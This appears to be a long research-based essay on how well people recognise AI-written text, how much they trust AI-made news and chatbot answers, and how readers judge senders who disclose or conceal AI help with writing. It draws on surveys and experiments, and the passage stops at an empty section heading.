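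As AI models make fewer mistakes, a mistake becomes stronger evidence that a person wrote the text, but correct text becomes only slightly stronger evidence of AI. Suppose half of a set of profiles were written by AI, and mistakes appeared in 2% of those and 20% of the human ones. A profile with a mistake would be 91% likely to be human (20 / (20 + 2)). A correct one would be only 55% likely to be AI (98 / (98 + 80)), because most people can write a short profile without a mistake. A ten-page essay without mistakes is stronger evidence of AI, unless the writer used a spellchecker.

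Mistakes are more useful for studying thousands of texts at once. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) counted spelling errors in each year's peer reviews for a large AI conference as an indirect sign of AI use. The researchers had first tried open-source detection software, but found that changing a few words could greatly reduce its confidence. They warned that better spellcheckers could also change the number of errors. Even a clear fall would not have shown which reviewers had used AI.

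### Confidence and accuracy

In June 2025, 76% of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could. Pew asked about all three together, so the survey doesn't show how people would have answered about text alone.

Boston University's *Public's confidence in its ability to evaluate AI-generated text cause for concern* (2024) reports a March 2024 poll with Ipsos in which 1,004 US adults rated their ability to judge chatbots' answers, for example by finding errors or recognising bias. This is related to recognising AI-written text but is a different skill, since someone who can find a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may still be unable to tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. Respondents averaged 3.26 out of 5, where 3 meant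 "neither agree nor disagree", so the average respondent was only slightly confident. The lead researcher compared this to a barely passing grade, but it was a self-assessment and not a test score.

People who have just read a text tend to be more confident, but they have little reason to be. Russell and colleagues' four inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average when judging articles of up to 1,000 words. They correctly identified 57% of the articles by GPT-4o but also attributed about 52% of the human articles to AI. More than 90% of the Vermont students thought they could recognize AI text at least sometimes, a modest claim that may well be true.

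Newer models are no easier to spot when they only revise a person's text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 214 regular LinkedIn users judged posts from before 2020, some of them rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small version of Google's Gemma 3. They were right 49% of the time and assumed a human author when unsure. This habit may have lowered their accuracy, because each participant saw three rewritten posts and only one original. They might do better in a feed where people had written most of the posts.

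Readers who are thinking about AI can also see it in text written entirely by people. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* (2025), human raters could label a text as human, AI or a mixture of the two. They called 12 of the 30 purely human texts mixtures and attributed another 13 to AI. The sample is tiny, and people who are asked to look for AI are probably more suspicious than people reading their email.

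### Readers who can tell

A few people are very good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell and colleagues asked five native English speakers who often used language models for writing tasks, such as editing and copywriting, to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a person or by AI. Half were by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and some of these had been paraphrased or written with instructions to sound more human. The majority of the five misjudged a single article. Only one of the commercial detectors in the study did about as well.

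These experts relied on particular words, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word and anything neutral in tone. One expert, who took informality as a sign of a human, caught only five of the 30 ordinary articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 written to sound human. The majority vote hid this because the other four experts did much better.

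The Czech study seems to contradict this, since it found no benefit from using AI frequently. But its participants read only short passages, and many may have used AI for things other than writing. In Russell and colleagues' study, people who used language models only for other tasks did no better than those who didn't use them at all. The benefit seems to come from reading and correcting a lot of AI prose. The researchers recruited the other four experts because they resembled an early top performer, so the study shows what some experienced people can do, but not how well the average frequent user would perform.

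### Writing to look human

Many writers now worry about being mistaken for AI. *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes a copywriter in Brooklyn who adds "hey yo, for real" and strings of exclamation marks to her posts. She finds it "icky" but thinks she needs to do it to sound human. A blogger who gave up AI and adds obscure quotes from the sitcom *The Office* still gets messages asking whether he uses it.

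People who do write with AI use the same tricks. One man told the newspaper that he removes the em dashes from his AI-assisted writing and leaves in accidental typos. An entrepreneur replaces each em dash with two smaller dashes to make it look handmade. If enough people do this, typos and missing dashes will no longer help readers identify human writing, and honest writers who use these tricks will have made their prose worse without any benefit.

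Writers seem to avoid only the signs of AI text they have heard of. According to research that Mezeklieva reviews, the use of "delve" in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, then fell after the word became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but fewer people had noticed, kept rising. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a popular tool called Humanizer that automates this avoidance by turning Wikipedia editors' list of AI signs into instructions for removing them.

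It is hard to say how common the fear is. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports it among professional content creators, but their income depends on how their writing sounds, so we can infer little about the public from them. Claims by companies that profit from the fear are even weaker evidence. The founder of Writehuman, which sells software that makes AI text sound human, told The Wall Street Journal that detectors increasingly flag text rewritten by people, perhaps because people are picking up AI's style. That is possible, but the claim also helps sell his product.

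Fear of detection doesn't always change what people write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people use a chatbot to write short essays about remote work, and warned 12 of them that detection software would check the result. Both groups copied almost everything from the chatbot. Readers who were shown pairs of essays and asked to choose the human one picked the warned writer's 54% of the time. Tabach concludes that the readers noticed something his measurements missed. However, his statistical test treated 1,999 choices as independent when they concerned only 41 essays, so a few convincing essays could have produced the whole difference. The writers also had nothing to lose if the software caught them, unlike a student whose degree is at stake.

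### Careful and non-native writers

False suspicion of AI use can harm people. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes quarrels between friends, disciplinary action against students and even death threats over suspected AI use, though in some cases the suspicion was correct. Careful writers are at particular risk because some readers treat correct writing as evidence of AI. One Vermont student said that if someone's writing is "too good", people will say it's AI.

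An accusation of AI use can also be a way of winning an argument. Morgenstern and colleagues showed the students an exchange in which one person says that ghosting, or ending contact without explanation, is never acceptable. The other replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Many students pointed to the dashes or the balanced tone as signs of AI. But others thought the first person didn't want to hear the objection and was using the remark to shut down the discussion.

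Even conscientious accusers don't always explain why they suspect a text. In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging text as AI-written mentioned a feature of the text. By September 2026, under 20% did. Editors increasingly just linked to a noticeboard about suspected AI text. This saves time when they have thousands of pages to check, but a writer can't rebut a reason that doesn't mention anything in the text. Three editors placed about 70% of the flags, though others later began linking to the noticeboard too.

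People writing in a second language may be suspected of using AI for opposite reasons. Stiff, textbook English may seem too formal, while mistakes may look like the work of a poor machine to readers who still think of AI that way. Writers who correct their mistakes with a chatbot may pick up words that chatbots tend to use. Most of the evidence for this bias, however, concerns detection software rather than human readers. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors that were 96% accurate on human-written text, but only 76% accurate on human text that a program had translated into English. It is debatable whether all the additional errors were false accusations, because a machine had chosen the English words. Still, a student who wrote every sentence of her essay in Czech would be right to feel wronged if her teacher said that she hadn't written it.

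## Trust in AI-written text and in the people who send it

Someone who says they don't trust AI writing may doubt that the text is accurate, that its publisher is honest or that its sender means it. People can have one of these doubts without the others. If a travel website publishes AI-written guides under the names of invented reporters, a reader who finds all the train times correct can rely on the guide and still think the publisher dishonest. Another reader who finds a wrong polling-station address in an AI-written newspaper article may stop trusting that article but keep her subscription because the newspaper corrects its mistakes. A woman whose worried nephew sends her a chatbot's advice about her cough can be sure that he cares about her and still ask a doctor.

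Most polls on trust in AI text measure trust in its accuracy or in publishers, while most experiments with letters and emails measure trust in the sender. The results differ enough that a finding about one kind of trust doesn't reliably predict the others.

### Comfort with AI-made news

*Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) presents a survey of about 12,000 adults in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. YouGov carried out the survey for Oxford's Reuters Institute in June and July 2025. On average across the six countries, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made by people with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by people.

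Even for news produced entirely by humans, 38% of respondents did not say they were comfortable. The 12% who said they were comfortable with fully automated news are therefore better compared with the 62% who said so for fully human news than with all respondents. That gap is 50 percentage points, which is still large.

The answers also depend on how much of the work AI does in the question. In the same survey, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting an article's spelling and grammar, 41% with it writing a headline and 33% with it writing the text of an article, in each case with some human oversight. That 33% is higher than the 21% for news made by AI under human oversight, perhaps because respondents took "news" to mean that AI also chose the story and did the reporting.

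Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers the same six countries plus Australia, Finland and Norway. The comfort figures hardly changed from 2025, and the small differences may come from the three added countries. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with AI-made news that has some human oversight. fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a page of research notes on the survey, puts comfort with human-made news at 67%. Over the same year, weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT rose from 34% to 51% in the six original countries, which means many people started using AI without becoming more comfortable with journalists using it to make news.

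According to a note at the bottom of Abu-Fadel's article, AI drafted it and human editors revised it, which is the kind of process respondents were asked about. Going by the survey, only about one in five people would be comfortable with this. The article's figures on AI use match those one of the survey's authors published two days earlier, so the process introduced no errors there. The survey's authors also used language models to help with their analysis and drafting, with human review, according to fg-zettelkasten.

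Comfort with AI-generated news varies much more between countries than it has over time. ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*, drawing on a separate 2025 Reuters Institute survey, puts comfort at 44% in India, 11% in the UK, and 10% in Belgium and Finland. An average of six or nine mostly rich countries is therefore a poor guide to attitudes in the rest of the world.

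### Less trustworthy but about as accurate

Simon and colleagues also asked whether news produced mostly by AI, with some human oversight, would have more or less of various qualities than news produced entirely by a journalist. They subtracted the percentage who answered "less" from the percentage who answered "more".

| Expected quality of mostly AI-made news, 2025 | "More" minus "less" (percentage points) |
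|---|---|
| Cheap to make | +39 |
| Up to date | +22 |
| Easy to understand | +12 |
| Accurate | −2 |
| Transparent | −8 |
| Trustworthy | −19 |

On balance, respondents expected AI-made news to be much less trustworthy than human-made news but about as accurate, since the researchers treat differences of two points or less as meaningless. The accuracy score combines views that differed somewhat by country, with people in Japan and Argentina more optimistic about most qualities and people in the UK more pessimistic. But the same people answered both questions, so differences between countries can't explain the gap between accuracy and trustworthiness.

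Their distrust seems to be aimed largely at publishers. Simon and colleagues suggest that people expect AI to benefit news organisations more than readers, by saving the organisations money. Only 33% of respondents thought that editors always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. Among those who strongly trusted the news in their country, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it. Few respondents can have known what happens in newsrooms, so most probably guessed based on their general opinion of journalists.

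If so, a promise of human oversight will mainly reassure the people who least need reassurance. That would help explain why adding oversight raised comfort by only nine points in 2025 and seven in 2026. Another explanation is that people believe in the oversight but still want a journalist to do the reporting. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could by asking people how they would feel about AI-made news if they were certain that an editor had checked every fact.

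Publishers already face low trust. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, just 37% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted the news in 2026. But in the 2025 survey, most people expected some news outlets to use AI more responsibly than others, with 43% expecting large differences and 28% expecting small ones.

### Labels on headlines

Most of these respondents were imagining AI-made news in general. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested reactions to particular headlines in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Participants thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about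 three times as large.

The researchers traced it to people mistakenly taking the label to mean that AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision. A newspaper that puts the label on a headline that a journalist wrote and a chatbot shortened therefore misleads most readers, even if it means to be honest. The label "AI-generated" was already vague in 2024, and it has become vaguer now that newsrooms use AI for so many tasks.

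AI labels on news are still fairly uncommon. In 2025, 77% of respondents in the six countries used news daily, but only 19% said they saw AI labels on it every day. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of people in the nine countries had seen one in the past week. Only about 15% said in 2025 that they always or often suspected undisclosed AI in a news story, with 30% in Argentina and about 10% in Japan and the European countries. A newspaper that labels its AI-assisted articles therefore risks losing some trust, while a rival that doesn't disclose its use of AI will usually avoid that loss.

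### Trusting a chatbot's answers

People who ask AI for information generally trust the answers. In the 2026 survey, according to Simon, 75% of users trusted the answers for factual questions, 76% for advice and 72% for news. These figures cover only users, so they don't contradict the finding that 12% of people are comfortable with fully AI-made news. Only 9% of people in the six original countries used AI for news, so if 72% of them trusted it, they would make up between 6% and 7% of the population.

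People who distrust chatbots tend not to use them, so trust among users will always look high. AI summaries in search results are a better test, because people see them without choosing to. In 2025, 50% of people who had seen these summaries said they trusted them, and many others were neutral. Some said they were more careful about health and politics, where they treated the summary as a first pass and then looked for other sources.

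People use AI for information more because it is convenient than because they trust it. In 2026, 64% said they used it because it gave faster or easier answers, and only 21% because its information was more reliable than they could get elsewhere. A person can therefore use a chatbot every day without thinking it especially reliable.

Whether this is risky depends on how often people check AI's output. In their US survey of May 2025, Kelley and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words whether they did so, and why. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including only 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked. The usual method was to compare the answer with other sources, such as a web search, which a quarter of them mentioned.

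Some checked because the result mattered to their work or an error would embarrass them. Those who didn't check said that they used AI only for fun, that they had come to trust it, or that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One admitted to "laziness". About 11% checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this method misses any error that looks plausible. A treaty dated 1847 instead of 1848, for example, would not arouse much suspicion.

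The share of people who actually check is probably lower than 75%. The figure is self-reported, and the question came straight after others about how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds, so respondents had just been thinking about good reasons to check. Clicking a link to a source is one of the easiest ways to check, but in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only a third of those who had seen AI search summaries said they always or often did so, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

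Among Kelley and colleagues' respondents, AI users and non-users were about equally likely to say that AI often makes mistakes. People who were very familiar with AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying so compared with those who weren't familiar with it. Respondents who found AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results compared with those who found it useless, although the margin of error runs from 8 to 54. Useful answers may lead people to trust AI, but people also have little use for answers they don't trust.

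### Finding out afterwards

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked US adults to imagine seven situations in which they learned afterwards that AI had done work people traditionally do. The work included the news article discussed earlier, a political speech, a painting and a song. Responses were more negative than positive in all seven situations.

People may have different reasons to object to AI writing depending on what kind of text it is. A candidate's speech is supposed to tell voters what the candidate believes, so that they can decide whether to give that person power. An article mainly has to be accurate, while people can enjoy a song even if nobody meant the words.

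Politicians have long had human speechwriters, and few voters seem to mind. Someone who objects to AI help with a speech could reply that a speechwriter has usually talked to the candidate and can refuse to write something dishonest. But some people who object may just distrust politicians. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, people were more pessimistic about politicians and parties using AI than about its use in any other sector. A voter could also think less of a candidate for using AI and still think the speech was good.

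The wording also pushes answers in a negative direction. Pew, for example, asked respondents to imagine a painting they "really like" and then "later" finding out that AI had made it. Someone who already really likes a painting has more room to like it less than to like it more. Finding out later also suggests that somebody kept quiet about the AI, so respondents may have been reacting partly to the secrecy. A question about a clearly labelled AI painting would have avoided this.

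Even so, many people don't mind. Sizeable groups of respondents said that learning about the AI wouldn't change their view.

### What readers think of the sender

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) uses the term "mental proofs" for the things people do to show others what they are thinking or feeling, such as whether they understand something or are sorry. A written apology that says exactly what went wrong and how it affected the other person used to be fairly good evidence of remorse, because the writer had to think about it. A language model can produce the same sentences for someone who hasn't. Even a customer-service chatbot can name its mistake, acknowledge the inconvenience and promise to put things right.

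Readers do seem to treat such messages as this kind of evidence. In two University of Michigan experiments, which one of the researchers described in The Conversation, more than 1,300 Americans aged 18 to 84 read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. The researchers told some that a person had written the message, others that AI had, and others that it could have been either. They told a fourth group nothing about the author, as in everyday life.

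Readers who knew that AI had written the message described the sender with words such as "lazy" and "insincere". Those who believed that a person had written the same text called the sender "genuine", "grateful" and "thoughtful". This drop in regard is called the disclosure penalty. But readers who were told nothing about the author thought as well of the sender as those who were told that a person had written the message, apparently because they didn't suspect AI.

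The Michigan readers were not asked whether AI had written the texts, which may explain why they did not show the widespread suspicion found in other studies. Kadoma and colleagues' participants, for example, had to say how likely it was that AI had written each freelancer's press release before they rated it, and that question would prompt people to look for signs of AI. The Michigan readers were also judging strangers. Someone who knows how the sender usually writes would be more likely to notice a change, such as when a brother who always sends two-line emails sends five polished paragraphs about his feelings.

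### How much of the text, and what kind

Few messages are written wholly by a human or wholly by AI, and readers can take this into account. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* describes an experiment in which 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from encyclopedia entries to letters to a friend in hospital. They rated the supposed writers before and after being told how much of the text was AI-written. The stated share ranged from 0% to 100%, and the researchers highlighted the sentences attributed to AI. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the percentages were random.

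The higher the percentage, the more the author's reputation suffered, but what suffered most depended on the text. The table gives estimates, calculated from the study's statistical models, of how far ratings changed on a seven-point scale when the supposed AI share was about half. (The calculation assumes that the models measure the AI share from its average, which fits the finding that readers didn't mark authors down when told the share was 0%.)

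| Rating of the author | Factual descriptions | Personal letters and emails |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Caring | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Competence | −0.6 | −0.3 |

AI use hurt writers' reputation for caring more in personal messages and their reputation for competence more in factual texts. The models show only that perceived competence fell less in personal messages than in factual descriptions, although the researchers say that AI use "boosted" it in personal messages.

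The readers' explanations follow the same pattern. The researchers sorted 929 comments by their main point, including 155 about each of these two kinds of text. For factual descriptions, 39 comments questioned the author's credibility or expertise, while 11 said that the text had lost its human touch or that AI was inappropriate. For personal messages, the counts were 7 and 51. People who distrust an AI-assisted encyclopedia entry thus tend to have different worries from people who distrust an AI-assisted thank-you letter. An editor's promise to check the facts might reassure people about the encyclopedia entry, but it wouldn't make them trust the letter more.

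Readers' tolerance for AI also depends on the text's purpose. One reader accepted a 10% AI contribution to instructions for industrial equipment, because AI seemed only to have filled in missing details. Another, told that AI had contributed 10% of an apology letter, questioned whether it was "truly sincere". Of the 183 comments that described AI as a helpful assistant, 125 were about texts to which AI had contributed less than half, while 77 of the 103 comments that complained about a lack of effort were about texts to which it had contributed half or more.

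Readers who were told that AI had written 0% of the text often became more positive. One praised a report's author as intelligent, capable and sincere for having written it without AI, although AI had written every word. This suggests that claiming to have written something without AI can improve a sender's reputation, whether or not the claim is true.

Some of these readers may have lowered their second rating because they guessed the purpose of the study. But the Michigan experiments used separate groups and still found a penalty, so such guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

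### Colleagues and professionals

The penalty persists at work, where people may care less about sincerity. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people in roles such as supervisor, professor and analyst less if they disclosed that they had used AI than if they didn't. The researchers think this is because AI use still seems somewhat illegitimate, as if it broke an unwritten rule about how to do the job. The penalty remained when they reworded the disclosure, and when they made it compulsory instead of voluntary.

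In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported four experiments, with 4,439 participants, on how people judge colleagues who use AI. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. The penalty also affected how people assessed job candidates. The experiments covered AI use at work in general, so they don't show how much of the penalty is specific to writing. But employees who expect the penalty have an obvious reason not to tell their managers when they use AI to write.

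A manager who penalizes a junior analyst for handing in a chatbot's report may have a fair concern that the analyst, who will have to answer questions on the figures, doesn't understand it. That concern is weaker when the manager can test the analyst's understanding by asking those questions. A manager who hears good answers and still marks the analyst down is probably reacting to the use of AI itself.

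### Honesty, silence and exposure

Senders therefore face a dilemma, because readers think less of them if they disclose that they used AI but usually don't suspect it if they say nothing. Senders who stay silent may even gain from using AI. In Röttger and colleagues' trust game, readers who didn't know about the AI passed on slightly more money to people whose paragraphs were AI-assisted.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell more when a third party exposed a sender's AI use than when the sender disclosed it. This makes sense, because an exposed sender seems both to have relied on AI and to have hidden it. A selfish sender would have to weigh this larger loss against the chance of losing no trust. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 20, staying silent would have the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of exposure was below 50% (0.5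 × 20 = 10).

The chance of being found out is probably far lower than that for one email to a stranger, but it builds up for people who write to each other often. If each AI-written message has a 2% chance of revealing that the sender used AI, the chance that at least one of fifty will do so is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The recipient may then wonder about the other forty-nine, as well as any messages the sender wrote alone. But someone who discloses AI use fifty times may also lose trust more than once. Researchers don't seem to have measured how trust changes over a long correspondence, whether or not the sender discloses AI use.

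The risk also depends on the reader. Most people are poor at recognising AI text, but the experts in Russell and colleagues' study, who often wrote with AI, rarely missed an AI-written article. A freelancer takes a bigger risk sending AI-written copy to an editor than to a client who doesn't write for a living, such as a plumber.

People who honestly disclose their AI use take the penalty and also make those who stay silent slightly less suspect. Suppose that AI writes 20 of every 100 messages and nobody discloses it. A reader who knew this would give each message a 20% chance of being AI-written. If half of the AI users disclose it, only 10 of the remaining 90 messages are AI-written, and the chance for each falls to about 11%. In practice, the Michigan readers didn't suspect silent senders at all, so there is currently little suspicion for disclosure to reduce.

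This calculation treats trust as something for senders to maximise. But if someone thinks her friend would want to know whether she wrote a letter herself, she has a reason to tell him even if he would never find out. Few people feel obliged to mention a spellchecker, though, and it isn't obvious how much help creates a duty to disclose. The Japanese readers' comments suggest that it takes much less for an apology than for a set of instructions. A rule that everyone must disclose any use of AI would therefore expose people to a penalty for help that many readers don't mind.

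### Does the penalty shrink with use?

In the Michigan experiments, people who used generative AI at least every other day judged senders who disclosed using it slightly less harshly than people who rarely or never used it did. The dilemma might therefore ease a little as more people start using AI. When the researchers said nothing about the author, frequent users were no more suspicious than anyone else that AI had written the message.

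In the Japanese study, readers who said they knew more about AI were more tolerant on most of the ratings. Schilke and Reimann, cited in that study's review of earlier work, likewise found that trust fell less among people with more positive attitudes to AI. The difference seems largest in hiring. In one of Reif and colleagues' experiments, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used it tended to prefer such a candidate.

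A manager hiring for an office job may see skill with AI as a qualification, particularly if the job involves a lot of routine writing, but an AI-written apology demonstrates no obvious qualification. This may be why frequent AI use made so little difference in Michigan, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

None of these comparisons proves that using AI makes people more forgiving. People who already approve of AI are more likely to use it and learn about it, and they would probably have been more tolerant anyway. As less enthusiastic people take up AI, frequent users may become less tolerant on average. To test whether using AI increases tolerance, researchers would have to give AI tools to randomly chosen non-users and, some months later, compare their reactions to AI-written messages with those of non-users who weren't given the tools.

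## Avoiding AI for texts that matter

Many people who fear that a reader would think less of them for using AI say they would rather write a text themselves when it matters to them. Texts matter for different reasons. A job application matters because of its consequences, a condolence letter because of the friendship, and a retirement speech because the speaker gives it in front of colleagues and under their own name. An essay matters because of what the student should learn from writing it, even if only a teacher reads it.

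People who agree with the Czech questionnaire's statement about avoiding AI may have very different reasons. A job applicant may fear that a chatbot will invent a qualification, while someone writing to a friend may think it insincere to use AI's words. A person giving a speech may want it to be their own, and a student may want to practice writing.

Better technology would remove only some of these reasons. If chatbots never made mistakes, the applicant could stop worrying, but the friend would still object just as much. The speaker might accept help with the wording after supplying all the stories and jokes. The student would gain nothing from a chatbot's essay, even a perfect one. People can also have several reasons at once, like an applicant who checks every fact but still wants to be able to defend each sentence at the interview.

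### Which texts people object to

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Novozhilova of Boston University asked 1,005 US adults how comfortable they would be with AI generating various kinds of writing (*Public perceptions of ChatGPT-generated text*). For every kind, fewer than half said they were comfortable. News articles (40%) and business reports (39%) ranked highest, while personal emails ranked second to last and school essays last (23%). Younger adults were generally more accepting, but they too were uncomfortable with AI-written student essays.

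The result for news surprised Novozhilova, who suggested that people see machines as more objective than journalists. The survey didn't test this explanation, and few respondents had likely read much AI-written news by then. The 40% is far above the 12% who were comfortable with fully AI-made news in the Reuters Institute's six-country survey of 2025, but the countries and questions differ too much to conclude that opinion has changed.

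Pollsters have since asked about more kinds of text, though rarely in the same words. In August 2023, YouGov asked Americans whether uses of AI were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable (*AI Technologies*, 2023). In April 2026, it asked Americans what they had used AI for and what they would not consider using it for. Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 how people would react if they learned that AI had helped with a speech or article they liked. The Independent's *‘Unacceptable’ for pupils to use AI to complete coursework, public says* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of 2,221 UK adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sets school exams. The table runs from the fewest objections to the most.

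| Use of AI | Objection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Never morally acceptable (US, 2023) | 24% |
| Email to a colleague | Never morally acceptable (US, 2023) | 27% |
| Help with homework | Never morally acceptable (US, 2023) | 33% |
| Letter of recommendation | Never morally acceptable (US, 2023) | 37% |
| Drafting or proofreading | Would not consider it (US, 2026) | 39% |
| Email to someone | Would not consider it (US, 2026) | 52% |
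| Poetry or lyrics | Would not consider it (US, 2026) | 56% |
| News article | Would like the article less (US, 2025) | 56% |
| Political candidate's speech | Would like the candidate less (US, 2025) | 71% |
| All of a pupil's coursework | Unacceptable (UK, 2025) | 89% |

Only rows with the same objection are directly comparable. For email, 27% called using AI immoral in 2023, and 52% refused to consider it in 2026. Attitudes may have hardened, and an email to "someone" may be more personal than one to a colleague. But many people also refuse to do things they don't think are wrong, and someone who types quickly and enjoys writing to friends may have no use for a chatbot.

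The order in the 2023 poll makes sense. A letter of recommendation is worth reading only because a particular person vouches for the candidate, whereas a news summary needs someone to vouch only for its facts.

The amount of help may matter as much as the type of text. In the British coursework poll, 46% thought it acceptable for pupils to use AI to improve punctuation and grammar, but 89% rejected using it for the whole assignment. Most of the other questions don't specify how much AI does.

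Pollsters seem to have asked little about wedding speeches, eulogies and love letters, so the best evidence on intimate texts comes from experiments. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran six studies with 3,935 British participants, who judged people for using AI on tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants were harshest about the personal texts, even when the person finished the text themselves, had good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

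Job applications probably fall somewhere in the middle. According to NatCen, a British social research institute, 53% of UK adults accepted using language models to help with applications, compared with 67% for search and recommendations. An application has serious consequences, but few people expect a cover letter to express deep feeling.

### What people do

More people accept AI for job applications than use it. *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* (Ipsos, 2025) reports a July poll of British adults aged 16 to 75. Among those who had considered applying for a job in the last three years, 27% had used AI to write or update a CV, and 22% had used it to draft a cover letter. These figures probably understate use by recent applicants, because some of this group never applied and others applied before ChatGPT existed.

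Estimates of how many US adults use AI to write messages vary widely. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) reports that 45% use it for personal messages, emails or social media posts. In AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), from the same month, 34% had ever used it to write emails, and YouGov's figure for April 2026 was 20%. Verasight's question was the broadest, since it included editing and social media, but its sample also probably contains too many AI users. Verasight recruits part of its panel online, and only 10% of its respondents said they didn't use AI in their personal lives, while about half of US adults told Pew several months later that they never use chatbots.

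With one exception, these polls don't distinguish between routine messages, such as an email to a landlord, and personal ones, such as an email to a grieving friend. TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards* reports on a specific kind of message, which one in eight Britons have used AI to write. But Christmas cards also vary in importance, from a card sent to a dentist out of duty to the only letter an aunt gets all year.

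Few Americans have AI write whole documents or messages that they send unedited. In August 2025, YouGov found that 8% of those who write with AI did this, or about 3% of all adults, since 60% never wrote with AI. By April 2026, it was 14% of the 41% who wrote with AI, or about 6% of all adults. These figures are small and come from an opt-in panel, so careless answers could account for some of them, and many of the messages were probably routine.

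The 52% who would not consider using AI for an email and the 20% who have done so are different people, because each respondent gave only one answer. The figures therefore don't show hypocrisy. To test for that, pollsters would have to ask the same people what they think of using AI and whether they use it.

*Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports a poll in which half of respondents said they would publish such work without disclosing it, despite believing that others should disclose it. However, the poll appears to come from Use.AI, an AI company with an interest in making undisclosed use look normal. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and "work" could mean anything from a product description to a memoir.

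ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a box in a San Francisco park where the artist Olivia Tai invited passers-by to confess an AI secret. One had used AI for a breakup text, and another for a letter to their girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday. People who fill in a slip for an art project aren't a representative sample, and some may have been joking. But Tai points out that calling it a confession implies at least a little guilt, and they had used AI anyway.

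Experiments also suggest that people feel guilty about using AI for personal messages. In five experiments that the researchers described on PsyPost, hundreds of people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI for appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters than when they imagined writing the messages themselves. Danielle Hass of Kennesaw State University, who ran similar and possibly the same experiments, told the Associated Press that previous experience with AI didn't make people feel less guilty. She thinks people feel guilty because they feel dishonest. If she is right, more use of AI for personal messages would not show that people had come to approve of it.

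### Who signs the postcard

In the 2023 GPT-3 postcard experiments of *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, participants often signed AI-written texts that they didn't feel they owned. Training the model to imitate their writing made no difference to this effect. The more influence participants had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs.

The second experiment added a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more willing to grant ownership of the text to this ghostwriter than to the AI, but they still tended to sign it themselves. The gap between who they felt owned the text and who they named as its author was therefore larger when they thought a human had written it. They gave much the same justifications in both cases. So the ghostwriter effect also occurs with human writers, and it doesn't show that people treat a machine worse than a hired writer.

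It may not show much dishonesty either. Unlike a signature on a student's essay, the name on a postcard shows who is sending their love, and few people would read it as a claim about who composed the sentences. OpenAI told customers at the time to publish GPT-3's text under their own name or their company's, and to state that AI had generated it. The participants who signed without mentioning AI followed only the first of these rules.

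The second experiment repeated the first one's finding with more people, though the same researchers ran both and used the same model. The freelance writers surveyed by Ivanova and colleagues loosely fit the pattern, since nearly half claimed full authorship of work they had written with AI. But they may have felt that they owned the work, in which case there was no gap between what they felt and what they claimed. Repeating the experiment with a current model and a text that matters more than a holiday postcard, such as a reference for a former employee, would be more informative.

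### The case for writing it yourself

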